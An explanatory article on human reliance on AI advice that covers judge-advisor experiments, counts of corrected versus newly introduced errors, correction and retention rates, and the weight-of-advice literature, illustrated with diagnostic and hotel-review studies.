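# How people revise their answers when an AI disagrees: corrected errors and new errors

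## Answering first, then seeing a different answer from an AI

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the decision. A doctor may see a program's diagnosis next to an X-ray, or someone with a cough may describe the symptoms to an app. Often the person already has an answer. If the AI's answer is different, the person can keep their own or switch to the AI's, and either choice can be a mistake because people and AI systems both get things wrong. Researchers study this choice by asking people to answer once before they see the AI's answer and once after.

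Suppose a radiographer, a health worker who makes X-ray images and in some hospitals also reports on them, looks at images of a patient's arm and records "fracture". The AI's answer is "no fracture", and the radiographer must now give a final answer. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, put 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students in situations like this. In one case, Patient 2 had an abnormality, but the AI answered with 99.3% confidence that the images showed none. A participant who had spotted the abnormality therefore saw a near-certain AI answer that contradicted their correct one. Patient 11 also had an abnormality, and the AI's answer was correct, with 83.6% confidence, so a participant who had missed it could correct the error. The AI's confidence was higher for its wrong answer than for its correct one, so the percentages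 were no help in telling these two cases apart.

Each participant worked through three cases, picked at random by the survey software from a set of 21. The participant looked at the images and answered whether they showed any pathology (disease or injury). A heatmap then appeared over each image, marking the areas that had most influenced the AI's output, and the participant could answer again. Finally, the participant saw a sentence stating that the images did or did not contain evidence of pathology, with a percentage, and gave a final answer. Apart from the heatmap, this is the standard three-step procedure, in which a person records an initial answer, sees the AI's answer and records a final one. The AI had performed well on its developers' own test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 cases, so participants often saw wrong advice.

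### The judge-advisor design

The procedure predates its use with AI and comes from the judge-advisor system, an experimental design that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). According to Treffenstädt's *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017), they saw that experiments on decisions dealt either with groups, mostly of equal partners who reach a judgment together, or with people on their own. Neither kind fitted the ordinary case of someone who takes medical or financial advice and then decides. The judge-advisor design gives people unequal roles. A "judge" forms an opinion without outside influence, receives an answer from at least one "advisor", and may adjust the opinion before giving a final judgment, for which the judge alone is responsible.

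Treffenstädt, who wanted to know how advisors react when people ignore them, objects that many of these experiments replaced the advisor with computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier experiments. Replacing the advisor also made the design easy to reuse with AI, since the experimenter only has to change the source of the advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adopted the design for this purpose, and it has become the norm. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them recorded the person's own answer before showing the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 also relied on lay people or online crowd workers rather than specialists such as radiographers.

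The middle step varies more than the other two. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some of the 420 undergraduates in one experiment read a single line giving "the correct answer", while others exchanged messages with an AI assistant that argued for its answer. The experimenters also used the initial answers to choose each student's last trial. They picked the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and assigned the assistant a wrong answer to defend.

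### Four outcomes of a disagreement

When a person and an AI disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. The person then keeps or changes the initial answer, so there are four possible outcomes. Researchers use different names for these outcomes, so the table lists plain names beside those of Schemmer and colleagues and those that Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi use in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026).

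| Initial answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome | Name in Schemmer and colleagues | Name in Campagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | beneficial revision | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | missed correction | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | harmful revision | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
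| right | wrong | right | right answer kept | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |

In the last column, "over-reliance" can include a person correcting an error by taking the AI's answer. The word usually means a mistake, but Campagner and colleagues use it for both.

A radiographer who had found the problem in Patient 2 could keep the right answer or abandon it (a harmful revision). One who had missed the problem in Patient 11 could correct the error (a beneficial revision) or keep it (a missed correction). Overall accuracy doesn't separate these outcomes. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced hospital doctors read children's X-rays without and then with an AI. With the AI, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a right one in 1.5%. The 2.6 percentage point rise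 in accuracy doesn't show that they lost roughly one right diagnosis for every three errors they corrected.

The three answers can be right or wrong in eight combinations, and in the other four the person and the AI agree at the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those four. If all three answers are the same, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. If the person abandons an answer that the AI shares, the change is hard to describe as reliance on either.

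People rarely change an answer that the AI shares. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment with a voice-based AI for self-diagnosis, participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the AI contradicted it and in 1.2% of trials where the AI agreed. They also took 1.8 times as long to decide after a contradiction. If people never changed a shared answer, every gain or loss in accuracy from consulting the AI would come from disagreements. Agreement can still do harm when the person and the AI make the same error. Participants were more confident after the AI agreed than after it contradicted them, which makes people less likely to recheck a shared error.

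### Questions with more than two options

When a question has three possible answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people in the United Kingdom read lists of symptoms and judged whether each fictitious patient had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, both before and after seeing AI advice. If the patient has a cold and the AI answers dengue, a participant who switches from influenza to dengue replaces one error with another. This is plausible because the researchers trained one of their two AI models mostly on dengue cases, so it answered dengue too often.

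Such a change from one wrong answer to another does not fit in the table of four. It leaves accuracy unchanged, but the person has still yielded to the AI, and the consequences can be serious, since someone who believes they have dengue may act differently from someone who believes they have the flu. The participant in the example could also keep influenza and stay wrong, or reconsider and correctly choose the cold, which neither they nor the AI had proposed. A third option complicates the remaining cases too, because a person who starts with the right answer may come to doubt it after wrong advice and choose an answer that neither had proposed.

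Published counts seldom isolate changes from one wrong answer to another, but a minimum can sometimes be calculated. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees sorted 100 images into three categories, first alone and then with an AI. Of their 1,300 initial diagnoses, 499 differed from the AI's. The doctors then adopted the AI's answer in 395 cases, kept their own in 90 and chose the third category in 14. Sixteen of the 395 adopted answers were wrong. The doctors lost 46 right answers overall, but in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their initial diagnosis. They therefore lost at most 13 right answers by adopting the AI's, so at least three of the 16 wrong adoptions replaced an answer that was already wrong. That minimum is small, but this AI was right on 95 of the 100 images. A weaker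 AI, or a question with many plausible diagnoses, would leave far more room for such changes.

### Why the initial answer matters

Some experiments don't record people's own answers before showing them the AI's, which makes it hard to tell whether the AI changed their answers. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI's suggested diagnoses stayed on the screen throughout, so the doctors couldn't record their own answer first. The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of these, and the doctor's leading diagnosis matched it in 29. The AI appears to have misled the doctors in more than half of those 51 consultations, but they might have reached some of the same wrong diagnoses without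 it.

The experimenters had also run the AI in the background of the other consultations, where the doctors could not see it. There the AI's main suggestion was wrong 47 times, and the doctors came up with the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of them. The cases were difficult ones, and doctors and software often fell for the same misleading signs independently. The AI's influence shows only in the gap between 57% and 40%, and with so few cases that gap was not statistically significant. (One of the authors works for the company that makes the system.)

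A comparison group of this kind gives an average, so it cannot show which of the 29 doctors would have been right without the AI. An initial answer records what each person thought about each case just before the advice arrived. Without it, Schemmer and colleagues write, how the person would have decided alone is "not traceable". They also give an ethical reason for wanting to know, which is that it is worse for an AI to lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis than to fail to correct a wrong one, even if the patient ends up with the same wrong diagnosis.

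Even when people have recorded an initial answer, they may later change it for reasons other than the AI. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians changed their initial diagnosis 50% of the time when they received suggestions and 46.9% of the time when they received none. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists changed an average of 72 fracture judgments between a first round alone and a second round with an AI, mostly from "fracture" to "no fracture". Only 49 of the 72 changes brought them into line with the AI's output. The doctors in Yi and colleagues' study dropped 33 right answers that the AI agreed with, and these changes also seem unrelated to the AI. They gave their second diagnosis three months after the first and spent a median of three seconds on an image, so some of the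 384 errors they corrected may also owe more to ordinary inconsistency than to the AI. Rainey and colleagues asked for the final answer straight after the AI's, which leaves less time for such unrelated changes.

Another weakness of the three-step procedure is that committing to an answer may change how a person then treats advice, whereas many tools in use show the AI's answer from the start. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares the two arrangements. One group of physicians reached a diagnosis before reviewing the AI's suggestions, and the other received the AI's input while reasoning. Diagnostic accuracy improved substantially in both groups.

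### Three traditions and three views

Psychologists who study advice-taking ask how far people move their answers towards an advisor's, whether the advisor is a person or a program. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, ask why operators rely on automation that is failing or ignore automation that works. Researchers in clinical decision support ask whether health workers diagnose and treat patients better with software than without it.

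Research findings have contributed to three views of what goes wrong when an AI disagrees with a person's first answer. The first is that people yield too little, so the typical failure is keeping a wrong answer when the AI's is right. Judge-advisor experiments support this view, having repeatedly found egocentric discounting, a tendency to give advice less weight than it deserves. The second is that people yield too much because of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it themselves. On this view, the main danger is giving up a right answer for a wrong one. The first two views therefore disagree about whether people should be encouraged to listen to the AI more or to resist it more.

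The third view is that we should worry about whether people can tell right advice from wrong, rather than how often they yield. Someone who always takes the AI's answer makes every beneficial revision and every harmful one, and ends up exactly as accurate as the AI. Someone who never takes it stays as accurate as they were alone. To do better than both, a person has to recognise when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and Raees and Papangelis base their definition of appropriate reliance on that ability. If people lack it, urging them to follow the AI more often corrects more of their errors but also introduces more new ones, and urging them to follow it less often does the opposite.

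Rainey and colleagues' results show why the dispute is hard to settle from accuracy figures alone. When the AI was right, participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6%. It would have reached 100% if they had always taken the AI's answer, so defenders of the first view can cite the corrections they missed. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%, which defenders of the second view can cite. Defenders of the third can point out that the same group of people both missed corrections and made new errors.

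## Counting corrected errors and new errors

Comparing accuracy before and after advice shows only the net difference between corrected errors and new ones. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) counted the two separately in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, a study of two early diagnostic programs, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference. Users entered a patient's findings and received a ranked list of possible diseases. The 216 participants were experienced internists, residents (doctors training in a specialty) and fourth-year medical students. Each listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases, first without a program and then with one.

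Participants listed the right diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it. They added it in 232 cases and dropped it in 117, about one loss for every two gains, for a net gain of 115 cases. Students gained the most.

These counts leave out what the program had suggested. A doctor who dropped the right diagnosis may have followed a wrong suggestion, or may have dropped it even though the program also listed it. The 232 gains would be impressive if the programs had listed the right diagnosis 300 times when doctors had missed it, but much less so if they had done so 1,000 times.

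### Switch rate, correction rate and retention rate

Three fractions supply the missing denominators. All of them require an initial answer, and all of them look only at disagreements.

Switch rate = disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements

Correction rate = errors the person corrects by adopting the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

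Retention rate = right answers the person keeps ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the correction rate and the retention rate in 2023, under the names relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, report both alongside the switch rate. (Numerical estimates need a different measure, the weight of advice, because a person can move part of the way towards an advisor's number.)

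Ideally, Schemmer and colleagues' correction and retention rates would both be 100%. The researchers doubt that anyone will achieve this in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot. Each rate is hard to interpret without the other, because someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a correction rate of 100% and a retention rate of zero, and someone who never switches has the reverse.

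In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the 100 people in the control group saw the AI's answer without an explanation. When the AI was wrong, they kept 71.9% of their right answers, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. But the correction rate was only 29.6%, so participants also kept about 70% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Keeping their answers about equally often in both situations looks more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to spot bad advice.

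A more useful comparison is between the correction rate and the share of right answers that people give up, which is 100% minus the retention rate. Here the figures are 29.6% and 28.1%. If people can tell right advice from wrong, the correction rate should be clearly higher. (Signal detection measures, borrowed from research on perception, turn the same comparison into a score.)

### A thousand yes/no questions

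Suppose a person answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 700 right, while an AI gets 800 of the same questions right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is right on 80% of the questions the person gets right and 80% of those the person gets wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Person wrong at first | 240 | 60 | 300 |
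| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

They disagree on 380 questions. The AI is right on 240 of those, or 63%, which is well below its overall accuracy of 80% because the 560 questions that both get right are not disagreements. So someone who knows that an AI is 80% accurate should not assume that it has an 80% chance of being right when it disagrees with them.

Now suppose the person corrects half of the 240 errors and changes a fifth of the 140 right answers to wrong ones. That makes 120 corrections and 28 new errors, so accuracy rises from 70% to 79.2%. The person has switched in 148 of the 380 disagreements, a switch rate of 39%.

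A person who can't tell which advice is right could switch just as often by choosing at random in which 39% of disagreements to switch. On average, this would correct 93.5 errors and replace 54.5 right answers with wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 73.9%. The other person has the same switch rate but is 5.3 percentage points more accurate because they choose better when to switch.

Always switching to the AI's answer would give 80% accuracy, 0.8 points more than the careful person achieves. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only if the final answers are more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. The careful person's reliance doesn't meet that standard, even though it raised their accuracy by 9.2 points.

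### A formula for final accuracy

The same arithmetic works for any person and any AI. Let H be the person's initial accuracy and A the AI's accuracy. Let x be the share of all questions that only the AI gets right, and y the share that only the person gets right. If c is the correction rate and r the retention rate, then:

Final accuracy = H + c × x − (1 − r) × y

In the example, this is 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.792. The formula assumes that people never change their answer when the AI gives the same one.

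The quantities x and y are linked. The AI's accuracy is made up of the questions that both get right plus those that only the AI gets right. The person's accuracy is made up of the questions that both get right plus those that only the person gets right. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared part, which leaves:

x − y = A − H

So the difference between the counts of the two kinds of disagreement always equals the difference in the number of correct answers, whether or not the errors are independent. In the example, 240 − 140 = 800 − 700.

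Someone who switches blindly at a rate s therefore ends up with an accuracy of H + s × (A − H), where H is their own accuracy and A is the AI's. Their accuracy moves towards the AI's in proportion to how often they switch, so on average it can never exceed the higher of the two. If the AI is less accurate than the person, every increase in blind switching lowers the person's accuracy.

To see what it takes to beat the AI, it helps to start from the AI's accuracy:

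Final accuracy = A − (1 − c) × x + r × y

The careful person in the example finished eight answers behind the AI because they missed 120 corrections and kept 112 right answers that the AI would have got wrong. If they had kept right answers at the same rate but corrected a little over 53% of the errors instead of 50%, they would have overtaken the AI.

In practice, a person's errors and an AI's errors are rarely independent, since a blurred X-ray, for example, is hard for both to read. The next table keeps the person's accuracy at 70% and the AI's at 80%, and varies only the number of questions that both get wrong. The last column again assumes a correction rate of 50% and a retention rate of 80%.

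| Both wrong | Only AI right | Only person right | AI right in disagreements | Best possible accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 100% | 81.0% |
| 60 (independent) | 240 | 140 | 63% | 94% | 79.2% |
| 150 | 150 | 50 | 75% | 85% | 76.5% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 80% | 75.0% |

As shared errors become more common, disagreements become rarer and the AI is right in a larger share of them. Switching becomes safer, but people have less to gain from it. In the bottom row, the person is never right when the AI is wrong, so the best policy is to take the AI's answer every time. Two experiments could find the same rates and starting accuracies but report different gains, only because the people and the AI shared more errors in one of them.

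When a question has more than two possible answers, the link between x and y still holds, but it doesn't cover every disagreement. The person and the AI can give different wrong answers, and the formula leaves out the gain in final accuracy when the person then finds the right one.

### Agreement with the AI

Many researchers also report how often people's final answers match the AI's. In the example, the careful person's final answers match on 768 of 1,000 questions, or 76.8%. A rate this high doesn't necessarily mean heavy reliance on the AI. The two agreed on 620 questions before the person saw any advice, so someone who ignored the AI completely would still match it on 62%.

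The same problem affects one of the three schemes that Raees and Papangelis found in their review of 22 studies, the one they call the traditional view. Ten studies use this scheme, which is based only on the AI's answer and the person's final answer. A person who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, and one who ends up wrong when the AI was right has under-relied. Everything else counts as appropriate reliance. On yes/no questions, that includes all the right final answers and no wrong ones, so the share of appropriate reliance equals accuracy.

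Another ten studies use Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, which covers only disagreements. The remaining two use the "dominance" view, whose labels also appear in Campagner and colleagues' work. This view names all eight combinations of initial answer, advice and final answer. The ear doctors dropped 33 right diagnoses although the AI agreed with them. Schemmer and colleagues' scheme leaves these cases out, but the dominance view counts them as "detrimental under-reliance".

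The choice of scheme greatly affects the results. In the example, the careful person gives a wrong final answer on 88 of the 200 questions that the AI gets wrong, so over-reliance is 44% under the traditional view. But 60 of those 88 answers were wrong before the AI was involved. The other 28 were right answers that the person gave up, which is 20% of the 140 that were at risk. Raees and Papangelis also print a formula that divides the same 28 new errors by all 380 disagreements, which gives 7.4%. All three figures describe the same behavior, so "over-reliance" rates from different papers can't be compared without checking the denominators.

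Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, study decisions in which people see the AI's answer from the start, so they give no initial answer of their own. They show that how often people follow the AI is, by itself, a poor guide to their accuracy. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it 70% of the time, their accuracy on yes/no questions can be anything from 40% to 100%. If they follow it at random, their expected accuracy is 58%.

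Accuracy alone doesn't show how many errors people correct and how many new ones they make. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow the AI 30% of the time instead of 50%, and it is right every time they follow it. With the second, they follow it 90% of the time, and it is right every time they override it. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would rate the two explanations equally.

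Schoeffer and colleagues therefore combine agreement and accuracy into a 0-to-1 score for the quality of reliance. But without people's initial answers, it is hard to separate their skill in judging advice from what they already knew. In the thousand-question example, a person who never looks at the AI scores 0.70, while the careful person, who uses the AI and gains 9.2 points of accuracy, scores only 0.56. At these levels of agreement, the score equals the share of the AI's errors that the person avoids, and someone who ignores the AI avoids more of them.

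### Good and bad changes depend on the AI's accuracy

The number of errors corrected for each new error depends heavily on how often the AI is right, which experimenters often set themselves. This ratio can therefore be a misleading summary of an experiment.

The program in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that participants saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers from it. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, did the same with a similar program and 24 reviews. Without this balance, each person would have far too few initially right answers followed by wrong advice to estimate a retention rate. Schemmer and colleagues' participants judged 16 reviews each and were right about 55% of the time at first, so even with the balance, each had only four or five such cases. If the AI had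 been wrong only 14% of the time, each would have had about one.

The raw counts don't carry over to ordinary use because they depend on how often the AI is right. The following estimates use the control group's initial accuracy of 55.5% and its two rates, and assume independent errors. If the AI is right half the time, the formula gives about 66 corrections and 78 new errors per 1,000 reviews, and accuracy falls to about 54.3%. (The participants' actual accuracy fell to 53.9%.) If the AI is right 86% of the time and people respond to it in the same way, the formula gives about 113 corrections and 22 new errors, and accuracy rises to about 64.6%.

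In practice, people might not respond in the same way. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on very capable systems and too little on weaker ones. So the second calculation is only a rough guide, but still better than the raw ratio.

The ear doctors in Yi and colleagues' study corrected more than eight errors for each right answer they lost, but their AI was right on 95% of the images. The published counts give only ranges for the correction and retention rates. The doctors corrected 379 errors by adopting the AI's answer and rejected right advice in at most 71 cases, so their correction rate was at least 84%. When the AI was wrong, they gave up 13 right answers and kept between 28 and 33, so their retention rate was 68–72%.

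That retention rate is about the same as for the people judging hotel reviews. The doctors were far more willing to accept right advice, but they don't seem to have been any better at resisting wrong advice, and they received very little of it.

### Changes that people would have made anyway

Some people change their answers on a second look, even without an AI. On a yes/no question, anyone who changes an answer after the AI disagrees ends up with the AI's answer, because it is the only other option. So a change that has nothing to do with the AI looks the same as a decision to follow it.

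Suppose that people would change 5% of their answers on a second look without any advice. In the thousand-question example, that would account for 12 of the 120 corrections and 7 of the 28 new errors. The AI would then have caused a quarter fewer new errors than it seems to have, and a tenth fewer corrections. The proportion is larger for new errors because there are fewer of them.

People sometimes change their answers on a second try even without advice, so measuring the effect of advice requires a comparison group that answers twice without it. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* included such a group, and its physicians changed their diagnosis almost as often as those who received suggestions. Friedman and colleagues had no such group, so some of their 232 gains and 117 losses may be changes that participants would have made without advice.

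An easier check is to count how often people change their answers after the AI agrees with them, since they can't be following the AI when they do. Such changes were very rare in the voice-based self-diagnosis experiment, which suggests that second thoughts explain little of the switching after the AI disagrees. However, the check probably underestimates how often people have second thoughts, because agreement makes them surer of their answers.

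### Unequal costs

One correction and one new error cancel out in an accuracy score, but if Schemmer and colleagues' ethical argument is right, the new error matters more. In the thousand-question example, always switching gives 240 corrections and 140 new errors, a net gain of 100. The careful person makes 120 corrections and 28 new errors, a net gain of 92. If a new error counts for just 8% more than a correction, the careful person's approach becomes the best policy.

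How much harm a mistake does also depends on its kind. Suppose people are judging whether X-rays show a fracture, all 120 corrected errors were false alarms, and all 28 new errors are missed fractures. If missing a fracture is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm, consulting the AI has done more harm than good, even though accuracy has gone up by 9.2 points. The correction and retention rates would be the same if the two kinds of mistake were swapped, so researchers need to report these rates separately for each kind.

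In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) account for the consequences of errors by scoring decisions on their expected payoff and comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. They distinguish between the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from failing to tell when to follow it. This distinction is useful because the two losses have different remedies. The person who switched at random in 39% of disagreements could gain 61 right answers just by switching every time, but to get more than 800 right, they would have to learn when the AI is wrong.

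Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more careful with advice. Haduong and Smith paid participants 50 cents for each right answer and, in one condition, also deducted 80 cents for each wrong one. Among people who saw no explanation of the AI's answer, the penalty lowered the retention rate by 6%. But the penalty was the same whether people made an error themselves or took it from the AI, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if one kind of error cost more.

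### Errors that match the AI's

A person who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may not have got it from the AI. The simulated consultations in which Cusacovich and colleagues hid the AI's suggestions from the doctors give an idea of how often this happens.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. In the main result, at least one was right in 75% of consultations with the AI's suggestions on screen and 65% of those without. The evidence of improvement is weaker for the doctors' leading diagnosis, which was right in 56.4% of consultations with the suggestions and 50.8% of those without (P=.08).

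When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 40.4% of those where it was hidden (P=.09). Cusacovich and colleagues call the matches in the second group "error concordance", because those doctors couldn't have adopted a suggestion they hadn't seen.

If the hidden consultations are a fair comparison, about 21 of the 29 matches in the visible group would have happened anyway, and the AI caused about eight. The estimate of eight is very uncertain. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. In 51 consultations, that could mean anything from no effect to about 19 extra matches.

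Extra matches aren't necessarily new errors, either, because a doctor who matched the AI's wrong diagnosis might otherwise have made a different wrong one. A better measure is how often doctors still reached the right diagnosis when the AI was wrong. This can be roughly estimated from the published totals by subtracting the cases where doctor and AI were both right from all the cases where the doctor's leading diagnosis was right. When the AI was wrong, doctors were right in 14 of 47 consultations (about 30%) with its suggestion hidden and 6 of 51 (about 12%) with it visible. The numbers are small, and the estimate doesn't adjust for which doctors saw which cases, but it suggests that at least some of the extra matches replaced diagnoses that would have been right.

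## The view that people keep their own answer too often

People who hold this view think that advice usually deserves more weight than its recipients give it. The low correction rate among the people judging hotel reviews is consistent with this view, but most of the evidence comes from questions with numerical answers.

To demonstrate egocentric discounting, experimenters have to work out how much weight the advice deserved and show that people gave it less. Showing only that people gave it little weight is not enough, since a bad adviser deserves little.

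### Weight of advice

The standard measure is the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives the example of a student who initially estimates that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, while an adviser estimates 1830. If the student settles on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the adviser's estimate, giving the advice a weight of about 0.27. The weight would be 0 if they stayed at 1905 and 1 if they adopted 1830.

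The canal opened in 1869. Both estimates are off by more than 35 years, but the point halfway between them is off by only a year and a half, because one estimate is too early and the other is too late, so their errors nearly cancel. When both estimates fall on the same side of the truth, the halfway point is better than one and worse than the other. The halfway point's error is therefore never larger than the average of the two errors, and it is smaller whenever the truth lies between the estimates.

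This is the reason for the usual benchmark of 0.5. Suppose that the person's and the adviser's estimates are right on average, and that their errors are independent and equally large. If the average squared error of each estimate is 1, a person who gives the advice a weight of w ends up with:

Average squared error = (1 − w)² + w²

The result is 1 if the person ignores the advice or adopts it completely, and it is lowest, at 0.5, when w is 0.5. The best weight is higher when the adviser is more accurate than the person. It equals the person's average squared error divided by the sum of both their average squared errors. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, the adviser's squared error is a quarter of the person's, so the best weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

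### What people do with advice

In three studies, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice, and in a fourth they measured what people would pay for it. Participants gave more weight to advice from good advisers than from poor ones, but discounted both. They formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

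In Yaniv's 2004 paper, people gave advice less weight than they should have. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, and each then saw an estimate drawn at random from those of earlier students. They earned a bonus for every final answer with a below-average error. On average they gave the advice a weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. They had no good reason to prefer their own first estimates, which were wrong by 56 years on average, compared with 50 for the advisers. Using the correct dates, Yaniv calculated the best weight for each answer, which averaged 0.44.

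Later work has mostly found the same. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people typically moved about 30% of the way toward the advice. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) searched the literature on five kinds of experiment for *Social information use and social information waste*, including some in which people watch what others choose instead of receiving advice. They counted 45 studies in which people used information from others too little and four in which they used it too much. Paying people for accuracy usually reduces this discounting but doesn't eliminate it.

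The largest summary, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2023), pooled 346 results from 17,296 people. Participants moved their answers 32% of the way towards the advice when the experimenters had described the adviser as low quality, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when they had described the adviser as high quality. Participants' age, their gender and the individualism of their culture made no difference. There were also signs that journals had published too few studies in which people moved only a little towards the advice, which would make the true figures lower.

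The benchmark weight of 0.5, which the 48% nearly matches, is right only for an adviser who is as accurate as the person being advised. If a high-quality adviser's errors were half as large as the person's and a low-quality adviser's were twice as large, the best weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. People's actual weights run only from 0.32 to 0.48. On these assumptions, they would be giving good advisers too little weight and bad ones too much, and urging people to listen more in general would help only with the good ones.

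### What discounting costs

People lose little accuracy when they discount advice from someone no better than themselves. The students in Yaniv's study cut their average error from 56 years to 45 by giving the advice some weight. Raising that weight by 0.17 on every question, to make up the average shortfall, would have reduced their errors by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant.

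The loss grows with the quality of the advice. The table below compares a person who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice with one who uses the best weight. It gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) as a percentage of the error without advice, and assumes independent errors.

| Source of the advice | Best weight | Error at a weight of 0.3 | Error at the best weight |
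|---|---|---|---|
| One equally accurate person | 0.50 | 76% | 71% |
| An AI with half the person's typical error | 0.80 | 72% | 45% |
| The average of eight equally accurate people | 0.89 | 71% | 33% |

A person who moves 30% of the way does about equally well in all three rows, and so misses nearly all the benefit of a better adviser. The bottom row is close to how people behave. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give about the same total weight to two, four or eight other opinions, as if the group were a single adviser. The case against discounting is therefore much stronger for advice from an accurate AI than for advice from a fellow student, although most of the classic experiments used fellow students.

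### What an average weight hides

An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or that three people in ten adopt it completely and the other seven ignore it. If the advisers are as accurate as the people they advise, the first pattern would cut people's typical error by 24%. The second would not reduce it, because each person ends up with one of two equally good estimates and none of the errors cancel.

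Real data contain both kinds of behavior. Of the 450 answers in Yaniv's study, 58% had a weight of 0.3 or less, 20% were near the middle, and 22% had a weight of 0.7 or more. Soll and Larrick also found that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them, and that averaging was more effective in a wide range of conditions. Choosing does better only if one source is clearly more accurate and the person can tell which. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* points out that people need enough data to identify the better source reliably. Such data may be available for a tested AI, but not for a stranger's guess about the Suez Canal.

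Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, describe advice-taking as deciding first whether to use the advice and, if so, how far to move. Their 436 participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Each question had two possible answers, and participants responded by placing a marker on a scale between them. One group then saw advice labeled as coming from an AI, while the other saw the same advice labeled as coming from other people. Participants in both groups could then move the marker.

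The label affected whether participants moved the marker. When the advice carried the AI label, they were about six percentage points more likely to move it for paintings, cities and incomes, and about six points less likely for sarcasm. This matched their beliefs about whether an AI or a person would be better at each task. Among those who moved the marker, the label made no significant difference to how far they moved it.

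Helmer, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, separated the decisions in a similar way across 49 studies with more than 100,000 observations. Their model sorts responses into declining the advice, adopting it and compromising, then estimates how far the compromisers move. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies varied a great deal, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

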